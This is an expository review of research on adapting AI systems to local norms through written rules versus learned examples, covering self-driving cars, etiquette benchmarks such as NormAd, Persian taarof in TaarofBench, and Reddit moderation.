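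Suryana and colleagues also showed the experts a video of a self-driving car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane was empty, but double yellow lines prohibited crossing into it. Several experts thought the car should cross the lines and overtake. They argued that a car following closely makes the cyclist nervous, and that a long queue behind the cyclist could create other risks. Only one expert, the only one who specialized in law, explicitly said the car should stay behind. Several of the others predicted that the human driver would lose patience and take over.

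A British participant pointed out that drivers in the UK may cross such lines to pass a cyclist who is going slower than 10 miles per hour. If the cyclist is slow enough, the dilemma doesn't arise in the UK, because the British rule includes this sensible exception. Some apparent conflicts between law and good sense are therefore gaps in one country's rules that could be closed by adopting another country's wording.

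A sample of eighteen experts, recruited through the researchers' contacts and by referral, can't show what the profession as a whole thinks, and the disagreement about local customs is between only two of them. But the full group's answers show that people who know the subject well don't think good driving is only a matter of obeying the traffic code. Those who would let a car break a rule cited safety at least as often as convenience.

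### Careful and competent drivers

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, someone drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver". The Act doesn't list everything such a driver does, and the standard isn't simply what most people do. A court decides whether the driving met the standard in the circumstances.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to self-driving cars. The government must publish a statement of safety principles that aims for them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To be authorized, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act counts a car as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offense is acceptably low. Perfect compliance isn't required, but a car that always sped to match the surrounding traffic would probably still fail.

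One advantage of the careful-driver standard over a rulebook in handling foreign customs is that no one has to rewrite it for each place, because what a careful driver does depends on local conditions. The standard also differs from imitating the average local driver. For example, a court might expect a careful driver to follow Rule H2 even where most drivers don't.

Its weakness is that whoever applies it must work out what counts as careful driving. A judge can do that after a crash, with time to hear both sides, but an engineer has to build the car beforehand. Judges and juries also rely on their own experience of the local roads, which a developer from another country may not have.

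Regulators have turned part of the standard into numbers. Suryana and colleagues describe guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe that model how a competent and careful driver would respond when, for example, another car cuts in or the car ahead slows down. The models compare cars on measures such as the time gap to the vehicle in front. They cover cases in which the same response, avoiding a crash, benefits every road user. They don't cover who should yield at a junction or whether to cross a double line to pass a cyclist, where helping one road user delays another.

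No company has yet had to meet the British standard in full. The Act became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government asked for evidence on what the safety principles should contain. It planned to allow small driverless pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Until then, Wayve cars carrying passengers in London also have a human supervisor on board, who can step in if the car misjudges a situation such as a pedestrian waiting at a side road.

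## Etiquette from 75 countries: how much a stated rule helps a language model

The best evidence in favor of written rules comes from tests on table manners, gifts and visits. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge everyday behavior in 75 countries, and how much it helps to tell them the local rule. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 65% of the time when told only the country and 93% when given the rule. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy rose from 56% to 90%. Both companies now have stronger models.

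NormAd is closer to pure rule swapping than most of the driving experiments. The model stays the same and only the text in its prompt changes, so any improvement must come from that text.

### One story with three amounts of help

NormAd's material comes from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to the customs of different countries. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 turn its entries into 2,633 short stories, each ending with a question about whether a character behaved acceptably. The correct answer is yes for 943 stories, no for 875 and neutral for 815. The researchers told GPT-4 to choose customs that would be inappropriate in other cultures and to leave out anything that might reveal the country.

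In one story, Chris has dinner at a friend's house and eats everything on the plate to show appreciation for the meal. NormAd records that in some countries, such as Egypt, guests customarily leave a little food. The first condition gives a model only the story and the name of the country, so it has to rely on what it learned about the custom in training. The second condition adds an abstract value, in this case respect for hosting traditions and dining etiquette. That hardly helps, because in many places a clean plate is the respectful choice. The third condition gives the model the rule itself, which is to leave a little food to show that one is satisfied. The model can then work out from the text that Chris behaved unacceptably. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judged this story incorrectly when given the value but correctly when given the rule.

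### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Rao and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best models scored below 82% even when given the rule, while people scored 95.6%. When given the country and an abstract value instead, models scored below 60% and people scored above 90%.

GPT-4 scored 87.6% with the rule, above the headline figure. Rao and colleagues note that GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it wrote the stories, which is apparently why they left it out of the headline figure. The next best model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 81.8%.

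They also report F1 scores, which combine two measures. For a given answer, such as "neutral", precision P is the share of the model's "neutral" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of the neutral stories that the model identifies. Then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8 give an F1 score of about 0.69. NormAd averages the F1 scores for the three answers, so a model that never correctly answers "neutral" can't score above 0.67. GPT-4 scored 0.34 with no context and 0.39 with the country, so the country's name added very little. It scored 0.52 with the country and a value, and 0.87 with the rule.

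Singh and colleagues used a corrected version of the test with 2,615 stories. The table gives the percentage of stories each model judged correctly.

| | Country | Country and value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash, all stories** | 65.3 | 71.5 | 92.8 |
| Acceptable behavior | 96.2 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Unacceptable behavior | 91.4 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
| Neutral | 0.0 | 14.7 | 84.1 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna, all stories** | 55.9 | 62.6 | 89.5 |
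| Acceptable behavior | 96.5 | 96.5 | 98.3 |
| Unacceptable behavior | 62.3 | 73.9 | 96.2 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 |

The human samples were small, so it is hard to tell how far these models still are from people. Rao and colleagues recruited three people each from China, India and South Korea for the condition that gave the country and a value, and used 12 stories per country. With only 36 stories, the human score could easily be off by ten points. The South Korean group's majority answer matched the official one for only 60% of the stories about unacceptable behavior. Nobody tested people who were given only the country.

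The 95.6% figure for people given the rule is also uncertain, because an appendix table reports 87% for what seems to be a similar check by crowd workers. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, both of the 2026 models apply a stated rule more accurately than people do.

### The trouble with neutral stories

Most of the improvement in the table comes from the neutral stories, and much of that has little to do with etiquette. A neutral story comes with a rule that does not apply to it. In one, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is to dress neatly. Anyone who sees the rule can tell it is irrelevant. Without the rule, the prompt only names Peru and asks whether Maria behaved acceptably, and no knowledge of Peru would lead to the answer "neutral". Singh and colleagues therefore argue that the models scored low when given only the country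 partly because they had no way to answer the question.

The comparison is fairer without the neutral stories. On the other 1,818, the figures in the table imply that Luna was right 80% of the time when given only the country and 97% when given the rule, so the rule eliminated about six-sevenths of its errors. This is good evidence for the moderate version of the claim, that new rules close most of the gap. Gemini had a smaller gap, and the rule raised its accuracy from 94% to 97%.

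Gemini's result also counts against the weak version, that new written rules are necessary, since it did nearly as well without being given any. However, it may have learned many of these customs from written descriptions, since the atlas and NormAd's stories are both public and may have been in its training data. It might do worse on customs that fewer people have written about.

Without the rule, Luna was too lenient. When it had to answer yes or no and knew only the country, it accepted 40% of the behavior that broke a local custom but rejected only 3% of the behavior that followed one. In 22 of the stories, someone in a Latin American country breaks a custom about gifts. Luna accepted the behavior in 19 of them, and Gemini in one. Luna would often wrongly reassure a traveler who asked whether a present was suitable, and one sentence about the local custom could prevent most of these mistakes.

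### An English-speaking default

In 2024, the top models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from the group NormAd calls African-Islamic, which includes Saudi Arabia. Singh and colleagues found that seven models, five of them small, averaged 63% for English-speaking countries and 58% for African-Islamic ones when given the country and a value. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points.

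The gap is larger when models have to give advice in their own words. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, wrote 9,261 situations based on the same atlas and asked three open models what a person should do. When the prompt didn't name the country, the share of answers that fit the local custom was 22 to 26 points higher for five English-speaking countries than for the others. Naming the country reduced the difference to between 7 and 9 points. The models seem to default to the customs of English-speaking countries when the prompt names no country.

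Arif and colleagues also varied the rules in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers that fit the local custom.

| Added to the situation | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Correct rule | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and correct rule | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false rule | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

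Giving the models the country and the correct rule closed about nine-tenths of the gap between their default advice and perfect agreement with local custom. This is a generous measure, because a model could score well by repeating the rule it had just read. Two other language models graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 86% of the time.

The results also bear on a prediction from Leibo and colleagues' theory that new written rules will work badly where they conflict with a system's trained habits. Arif and colleagues looked at customs outside the English-speaking countries that contradicted the models' default advice. The models followed the stated rule in 61% to 67% of these cases when the prompt didn't name the country, and in 88% to 92% when it did. Trained habits did interfere, but much less when the prompt indicated where the unfamiliar rule applied. Developers train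 these models to follow instructions, which may make them more likely than people to follow new written rules.

### When the rule is wrong

Because the models followed the rules they were given, false rules made all three models' advice worse than it had been with no information (last row of the table). One false rule, for example, was that people in Indonesia open a gift as soon as they receive it, when in fact they don't.

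The false rule often overrode correct information about local customs that the models still had. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama from using the false rule while it wrote its answer, the share of answers that fit the local custom rose from 18% to 58%, about the same as when the prompt contained no rule. In Gemma, the share rose from 14% to 67%.

An engineer who swaps a model's rules can therefore expect it to follow the new ones, but an outdated or stereotyped rule could make it behave worse than if it had no rules. Fine-tuning on examples with false rules raised the share of good answers when the rule was false to between 85% and 93%, and made the models only slightly worse when the rule was correct. This makes a model safer to use with unreliable rules, but it requires changing the model as well as the rules.

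### Finding the right rule

NormAd's third condition gives the model the rule that applies to each story. In real use, an assistant gets a question and perhaps a handbook with hundreds of entries, and has to find the relevant entry before applying it. A high score in the third condition is evidence that a model can apply a rule, but not that it can find the right one.

Singh and colleagues tested part of this by asking models only whether a supplied rule was relevant to the story. Gemini recognized about 97% of the relevant rules, but the published figures imply that it also accepted about 16% of the irrelevant ones. Suppose only one rule in a 50-rule handbook applies. If Gemini checked each rule separately with these error rates, it would usually pick out the right one along with about eight others. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since a model that reads the whole handbook can compare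 the rules.

Supporters of written rules can reply that a large model can search a full rulebook by itself. The simplest test would be to give a model the story and everything the atlas has on that country. Neither NormAd nor the 2026 audit includes this test, although current models can read texts of that length and would probably do well.

Automatic searches have had mixed results. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, connected models to a large collection of cultural facts and tested them on NormAd. Searching the collection often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse. Web search worked better and raised the score of an older Gemini model, perhaps partly because it could find the atlas. But neither kind of search made a significant difference when people from ten countries rated the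 model's stories about their own cultures.

In *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model reads a question and writes down the norms that apply, and a second, smaller model uses them in its answer. On 483 questions about local customs and laws, the small model mentioned a relevant norm in 52% of its answers when it worked alone and 84% when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the norms. Supplying the three closest matches from a library of 2,016 written norms didn't help. The small model then mentioned a relevant norm in 49% or 51% of its answers, depending on the search method. The library came from different sources than the questions, so it may often have lacked the right norm. Still, Opus did well without a library, which suggests that a strong model can often supply the relevant norm from what it learned in training.

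Using several customs at once is harder. Each question in *CultureForest* (2026), another test based on the atlas, depends on three norms that the model must already know. The leading models chose the best of four options more than 90% of the time, but when they had to judge each option separately and get all four right, the best score was 53%. Part of this drop comes from the stricter scoring, because a model that was right about each option 85% of the time would get all four right only about 52% of the time. Still, people who consult an assistant every day would notice a 15% error rate.

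### Customs that fit in an atlas

Every rule in NormAd is a custom that someone has put into words. Many were unwritten conventions until the atlas described them, so the results are good evidence that writing such conventions down works, but they can't show the same for tacit conventions. For example, an atlas can include a rough summary of how close to stand in conversation, but a test based on the atlas will then use the summary as if it were the norm itself. The atlas also has a heading for Persian ritual politeness, which researchers have since tested separately.

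Even when a custom is easy to state, the rule may leave out its limits. *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out that the Egyptian custom of leaving food on the plate is a way of thanking a host, so it may not apply in a restaurant. A drafter could add this exception in a few words, but would need more work to specify how much food to leave or what to do when the host keeps offering more.

In a British story from NormAd, Alice confirms a time with her host and arrives ten minutes late. The rule is to arrive within the agreed time, so the official answer is that she behaved unacceptably. Luna called her behavior acceptable in all three conditions, even when given the rule. It may have failed to apply the rule, or its answer may have reflected the fact that plenty of British hosts wouldn't mind a guest arriving ten minutes late for dinner. In the second case, Luna lost a point for an answer consistent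 with British manners that the written rule omits.

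## Persian ritual politeness: what models learned from examples

A taxi driver in Iran may tell a passenger at the end of a ride that it is free. A visitor might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian passenger would insist on paying, and the driver would normally take the money, because both understand the offer as a courtesy. This is taarof, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse, and refuse things they want. For example, a guest turns down food before taking it, and the host keeps offering because the first refusal may not be sincere.

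Taarof is probably harder to write down than most of the customs in NormAd, because what people say often differs from what they mean. In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) argue that taarof depends too much on context to encode easily as explicit rules, and that Persian speakers learn it through years of practice and correction. They built a test, TaarofBench, and tried to teach the custom to a language model through examples.

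### Coffee from the boss, tea from an employee

The Cultural Atlas, which supplied NormAd's rules, also has a simple rule for taarof, which is to refuse tea or sweets when they are first offered. TaarofBench applies it to a scene in an Iranian office, where a boss gets up to pour coffee and asks whether an employee wants some too. The employee should decline before accepting.

In another scene, a meeting has just ended, and an employee who has brought traditional drinks from their culture for everyone offers the chief executive a special tea. This time the chief executive should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful, but a model that knew only the one-line rule would get this wrong.

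In a third scene, a cooking instructor asks a student to taste a homemade cake, and the student should agree although the instructor ranks higher. A rule to refuse offers from superiors and accept offers from subordinates would therefore give the wrong answer. A rule to accept at once when someone has made or brought something special and wants others to try it would work better. It covers the tea and the cake, but not gifts. An employee should first protest at an end-of-year present from the chief executive, while an honored guest at a gala should accept a souvenir immediately. Repeated offers also change the right response, so a guest who has already declined chocolate a couple of times should take a piece when the host keeps insisting.

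A written guide can include all of these exceptions, and a page or two might cover most of the published scenes. So the scenes are good evidence that one line is too short, but not that a longer guide would fail.

### Five models and 33 people

Sadr and colleagues collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources. They based 150 scenes on these, and GPT-4 wrote two variations of each, bringing the total to 450. Five native Persian speakers with relevant expertise reviewed them. About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. The model under test plays one of the two people and replies once. GPT-4 then compares the reply with a written description of the expected behavior and marks it right or wrong.

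The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups. One group was heritage speakers, who grew up outside Iran with Persian as a family language.

| | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
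|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with the custom. The non-Iranians' score suggests that ordinary good manners are enough for about two in five of the taarof scenes, such as giving an older person the better seat, so a model's score of 40% is little evidence that it knows taarof. The high scores in the last column aren't strong evidence either, since a model that always takes offers at face value would do well when taarof is out of place.

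All five models did best on gifts, perhaps because people in China, Japan and Arab countries also refuse gifts at first. They had the most trouble with compliments, which the recipient should play down, and with requests, which should be hesitant or indirect.

A program that classifies text by politeness rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% fitted the custom. In one scene, a co-worker offers to share some lunch, and the model says it would love to try some and asks what there is. That is friendly, but an Iranian would expect a refusal first. A developer who checked a localized assistant only for politeness would miss most of these mistakes.

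Translating the prompts into Persian raised the models' scores in scenes that called for taarof. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25, and Llama 3 and Dorna gained 11 to 13. The translation added no rules, so the larger models must already have learned a good deal about taarof that they didn't use in English, even though the English prompts placed every scene in Iran. Deleting the words "in Iran" made little difference to the three larger models' scores. This is evidence against the weak version of the claim, that new written rules are necessary, because changing the language produced much of the improvement a written rule would have been meant to produce.

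### Twelve examples and two kinds of training

Sadr and colleagues then tried three ways of improving Llama 3. The simplest was few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt without retraining the model. They used twelve examples, one for each topic in the test.

The second was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on scenes paired with good answers. If x is a scene and y₁, y₂, … are the successive words of a good answer, training adjusts the model to reduce

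−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next word. In other words, the model becomes more likely to write that answer, word by word. It never sees a bad answer.

The third was a kind of preference training called Direct Preference Optimization. Each training example contains a scene, a good answer g and a bad answer b. Training reduces

−log σ(β[log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

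Here π(g) is the probability the model now gives to the good answer, and π₀(g) is the probability it gave before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change counts. At the start nothing has changed, so the bracket is 0 and σ is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 4 and σ rises to 0.8.

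If training doubled both probabilities instead, the bracket would still be 0 and the model would have gained nothing. This may be why the method suits taarof. The bad answer is often a warm, fluent acceptance, so becoming more polite in general doesn't help. The model has to learn what separates the two answers, usually the initial refusal.

The researchers kept 105 scenes for testing and made sure none was a variation of a training scene. Going by the reported percentages, taarof was expected in 78 of them.

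| Llama 3 | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Twelve examples | 57.6% | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Preference training | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The model got 45 scenes right with twelve examples, 46 after supervised fine-tuning, and 62 after preference training. Both kinds of training also improved its scores on scenes where taarof was out of place, so they had not just taught it to refuse everything, though the twelve examples may have.

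Preference training probably did outperform supervised fine-tuning for this model and this data, but the result may be weak evidence about the two methods in general. Supervised fine-tuning went through the data ten times, and preference training only three. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 93.5% on the taarof scenes it had trained on and 59.0% on new ones, so it had apparently memorized much of its training data. A shorter run might have done better. After preference training, the model scored lower on the training scenes (68.4%) than on the test scenes (79.5%). Models don't usually do better on unfamiliar material, so the test scenes may have been easier for it. Its score over both sets together was about 71%, which is further below the native speakers' 81.8% than its test score was.

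A larger study of Arab customs found that neither supervised fine-tuning nor Direct Preference Optimization was clearly better. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, trained three small models with both methods and tested each in English and Arabic. Each method scored higher on cultural appropriateness in three of the six comparisons.

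The examples in the taarof study came from the five models and GPT-4, not from recordings of Iranians. Sadr and colleagues sorted the five models' answers by comparing them with the written expectations, and filtered GPT-4's by hand. Llama 3 therefore learned from examples people had chosen using written rules, unlike Wayve's cars, which learned from what local drivers did.

### Training on Persian text

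Training a model on more Persian text doesn't seem to teach the custom. Dorna scored 40.7% on the taarof scenes in English, slightly below the Llama 3 model it came from. In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) compared a later version of Dorna with its base model, Llama 3.1, on 81 Persian customs and superstitions. For each, the models judged one scene where someone follows it and one where someone breaks it.

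The base model accepted 63% of the correct behavior and rejected 73% of the violations. After the Persian training, it accepted 91% of the correct behavior but rejected only 30% of the violations, and its average accuracy fell from 68% to about 61%. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that a model learns to accept anything that sounds traditional because Persian texts mostly mention traditions approvingly. If so, ordinary text lacks the bad answers that preference training supplies. *TARAZ* (2026), a test of short answers about Persian culture, also found that models fine-tuned on Persian scored far below the others.

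### The written guide that nobody tried

Sadr and colleagues never gave a model a written guide to taarof. They compared models given examples or training with models given neither, so their study does not show that written rules fail. Testing written rules would be easy, because their appendix already lists about 30 one-line descriptions of taarof, each with its source. Someone could add the exceptions, put the list in Llama 3's prompt and test the model on the same 105 scenes.

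In Arif and colleagues' test, small models gave much better advice when the prompt stated the local rule, which suggests that a guide to taarof would help. But each of those prompts contained the one rule that mattered. With a guide, the model would have to work out whether the boss's coffee or the employee's tea fell under the rule or an exception.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison. In their test, the small model mentioned a relevant norm in 59% of its answers after either few-shot examples or supervised fine-tuning. It did so in 77% when a larger model, trained for the purpose, wrote down the norms for each question, and in 73% when the larger model wrote them without that training. Human raters who checked 50 of the questions found a similar advantage for the written norms over supervised fine-tuning.

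As in Arif and colleagues' test, though, a model could score well by repeating a norm it had just read. On a second set of questions, supervised fine-tuning scored 35% on a stricter measure, the share of an answer's claims about norms that matched the reference, compared with 28% for providing the written norms.

A small model may not apply a guide well. The seven models in Sakhaeirad and colleagues' study correctly answered 77% of factual questions about Persian culture but only 55% of questions that required applying a custom to a new situation. However, the second set of questions may have been harder, and the models had to answer from memory, without a text to consult.

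Written norms can also guide training without appearing in the prompt. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model on pairs of better and worse answers to social situations from 19 cultures, then used its scores to train language models. On a five-point scale of cultural fit, this raised one small model from 3.27 to 3.69. When they added another grader that checked whether each answer was based on the relevant written norm, the score rose to 3.86. The extra gain was smaller for two other models, and one of them did slightly worse on a separate test. Still, the result suggests that developers can combine rules and examples.

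### What counted as a right answer

Each expected answer in TaarofBench is a short rule, so the test, like NormAd, covers only what its makers could put into words. If Iranians also judge a refusal by its warmth, or by how long the speaker hesitates, a model could get full marks without learning any of that.

Native speakers gave the expected answer in only about four out of five taarof scenes, so some of the written expectations may be too rigid. Customs also vary with age, region and how well people know each other. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that taarof is too narrow a subject for measuring how well a model fits a culture. The objection is fair, but a narrow test is useful for studying how a model learns a particular custom.

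GPT-4 was a fairly reliable judge, agreeing with people on 47 of 50 answers, but some of its decisions look odd. In one scene, a grandfather offers his grandchild the front seat of a car. Llama 3 asked to sit in the back both before and after training, leaving the front seat to the grandfather. The judge rejected the earlier answer, which gave enjoying the view as the reason, but accepted the later one, which gave not wanting to take the grandfather's seat. In another scene, a friend offers to pay for popcorn at a movie theater. The trained model correctly insisted on paying, and the judge accepted its answer even though the explanation was "You're a guest in our home."

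Persian answers may be harder to judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that a model acting as judge missed refusals in Persian unless they came at the start of the answer, and that these refusals were often indirect. The models were refusing unsafe requests rather than polite offers such as tea, but a judge with the same weakness would have underestimated how much the Persian prompts helped.

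Some correct answers relied on gender stereotypes. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o refused, as taarof requires, but explained that men customarily pay. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, it refused, saying that sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". Sadr and colleagues tested this with 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in the other person's gender and had the same expected answer. GPT-4o was right 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when he was a man. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar gap. Some research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women, which might account for part of the difference. But a model that refuses on the basis that men should pay will give the wrong answer when another man offers to pay.

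### Later turns and newer models

A single reply covers only the beginning of most taarof. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A model that always refused would pass a test of the first turn but wrongly refuse the third offer. Real exchanges don't always stop at three, so the guest has to judge whether the host is sincere. TaarofBench includes a few later moments, such as the host who insists on the chocolate, but it describes the earlier turns instead of having the model take part in them. *CultureConverse* (2026) tests assistants in multi-turn conversations, but it covers East and Southeast Asia. Nobody seems to have published such a test for taarof.

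No one seems to have rerun TaarofBench on 2026 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still cites the 2025 gap between models and native speakers. The models tested in 2025 are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. In Liang and colleagues' study, three newer and larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness without special training. The best small model trained on Arab customs scored 4.5.

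Newer models still make mistakes about cultural norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after testing models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A rerun of TaarofBench would be most useful if it gave each new model the same scenes with no help, with a written guide and with twelve examples. If the guide worked as well as the examples, most of what Llama 3 lacked could have been supplied as written rules. If the models could recite the guide but still refused the employee's tea, they would need more than a written guide.

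## Online communities: posted rules and what moderators actually remove

Reddit is a discussion site with more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, each about its own topic. Volunteer moderators write each community's rules and enforce them by removing comments and banning users. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 communities. In principle, an AI moderator could move to a new community by swapping in that community's rules. Researchers can compare the posted rules with what moderators actually removed.

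In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) collected 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 top subreddits had removed over ten months, and inferred norms from what the comments had in common. They distinguish macro norms, which apply on most of Reddit, from meso norms, which certain groups of communities share, and micro norms, which belong to individual communities.

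*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) describes eight macro norms, drawn from comments that would count as violations in at least 85 of the 100 communities studied. Most of the norms are easy to guess, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. But moderators in most communities also removed criticism of moderators, and in 2016 they tended to remove comments about Donald Trump. The researchers knew that a moderator had removed each comment but not why, so a comment about Trump might have been removed because it was rude, off topic or just unwelcome.

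### Scoring phrases by their link to removal

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) looked for more specific criteria in the same removals. For each community, they trained a small language model on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. During training, the model splits a comment into two pieces, scores each one, and combines the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. This training also allows it to score a phrase by itself. A score near 1 points strongly to removal, while a score near 0 means the comment will probably stay up.

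For example, the word "Russian" scores 0.56 on average but 0.96 in r/politics, where users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. "Do you speak English" scores 0.94 there for the same reason.

To combine two pieces of a comment, the model adds their log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is a piece's score. Suppose the rest of a comment scores 0.27 by itself (log odds −1). In r/politics, "Russian" adds 3.2, for a total of 2.2, and the whole comment scores 0.90. In a community where "Russian" scores 0.56, the word adds only 0.24, and the whole comment scores 0.32. The model therefore predicts removal in r/politics but not in the other community.

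These scores are higher than the actual chances of removal. Removed comments make up half of the training data, but only about 5% of comments on Reddit, according to Kim and colleagues. After correcting for this, a score of 0.96 means about a 56% chance of removal, and 0.56 means about 6%.

Communities also differ in how they treat the same behavior. "Holy shit" scores 0.51 in r/politics and 0.84 in r/history, or chances of about 5% and 22%. Kim and colleagues sorted the language of personal attacks into nine kinds. Direct insults to someone's intelligence average 0.84, while presumptuous advice averages 0.57. One community was much more tolerant of such advice than of other attacks, perhaps because its members come for advice. Many communities post some version of "Be civil", but a model given only those words would have no information about these differences.

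Moderators of r/Games, a video game community, were unusually likely to remove comments that mentioned San Francisco or Utah, apparently because they are strict about off-topic discussion. They also often removed criticism of game companies, which common rules about civility and quality don't clearly forbid.

Posted rules already covered some of the seemingly hidden criteria. In r/fantasyfootball, whose members manage imaginary teams of real players, phrases like "should I use" predict removal, but a posted rule bans separate threads about a member's own team. Kim and colleagues couldn't check whether the removed comments broke that rule because their data didn't include the threads.

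Most of the criteria in these examples are unwritten rather than tacit, because moderators could state them as rules once someone noticed the pattern. In r/politics, for example, a moderator could post a rule against accusing other users of being Russian spies. That would work better than a list of suspicious words because it would still allow comments about a Russian election. But the method only finds criteria that show up in short phrases, so it would miss most tacit conventions.

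### Giving a language model the posted rules

Kim and colleagues also tested how well ChatGPT predicted removals in 97 communities. Its average F1 score was 0.56 when the prompt didn't identify the community, 0.70 when the prompt named it, and 0.68 when the prompt contained its rules. A small model fine-tuned on each community's past removals scored 0.81. The rules may have added little because roughly 70% of violations are for incivility, hate speech, spam and similar content, which ChatGPT already classifies as unacceptable.

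The comparison was also biased against the rules. When the prompt included the rules, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether a text was prohibited, but when it gave only the community's name, they asked whether moderators would delete the text, which is what the test measured. They also obtained the rules through Reddit's data interface, which supplies only current rules, so ChatGPT probably received rules from years after the removals.

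Even so, the rules helped in some communities with unusual customs. They raised ChatGPT's score from 0.57 to 0.70 in r/Games, where the fine-tuned model scored 0.85, and from 0.32 to 0.48 in r/fantasyfootball, where the fine-tuned model scored 0.82. The rules closed almost half of the gap between the two models in r/Games and about a third in r/fantasyfootball, which is less than the moderate version of the claim requires.

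A community's past moderation decisions can be useful in other communities. For *MoMoE* (2025), Goyal, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models, each on comments from a different community, and had them vote on comments from 30 other communities. The best version scored 0.72, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 without any examples. One version's scores ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch, a video game community. The researchers didn't tell the models which community a comment came from, so the study measures how far moderation habits carry over and doesn't test how well a model applies new rules.

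*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply a particular community's rules, using 13,371 violations from 1,989 communities. A model reads a community's description and full list of rules, then a comment, and picks the rule that the comment breaks or answers "No rules broken". Each violation is paired with a comment that moderators left alone in the same discussion, so a model that always answered "No rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 57.7% when it also saw the surrounding discussion.

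GPT-5.2 scored poorly, but the 50% baseline makes its score look worse than it is, because a moderator could reach that baseline by never finding a violation, which would make it useless. GPT-5.2 picked the correct rule for 43% of the violations and cleared 72% of the other comments. Newer models would probably do better.

GPT-5.2 was 69% accurate on civility rules and 63% on self-promotion rules, but only 43% to 47% on rules about low effort, relevance and evidence. Communities post the latter rules too, but the wording rarely makes clear what counts as low effort. Some rules deliberately leave the decision to moderators. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) reports that posts in r/Minecraft may be removed for excessive self-promotion "at the discretion of the mod team".

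In one case from *PluRule*, members of r/santamonica were arguing about a hotel development. One user told another, "You must work for Dell," and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". The correct answer was a rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree. GPT-5.2 was given that rule but chose the one about respecting other members. The rule against calling people shills is much like the custom that Kim and colleagues found in r/politics, except that r/santamonica's moderators had written it down.

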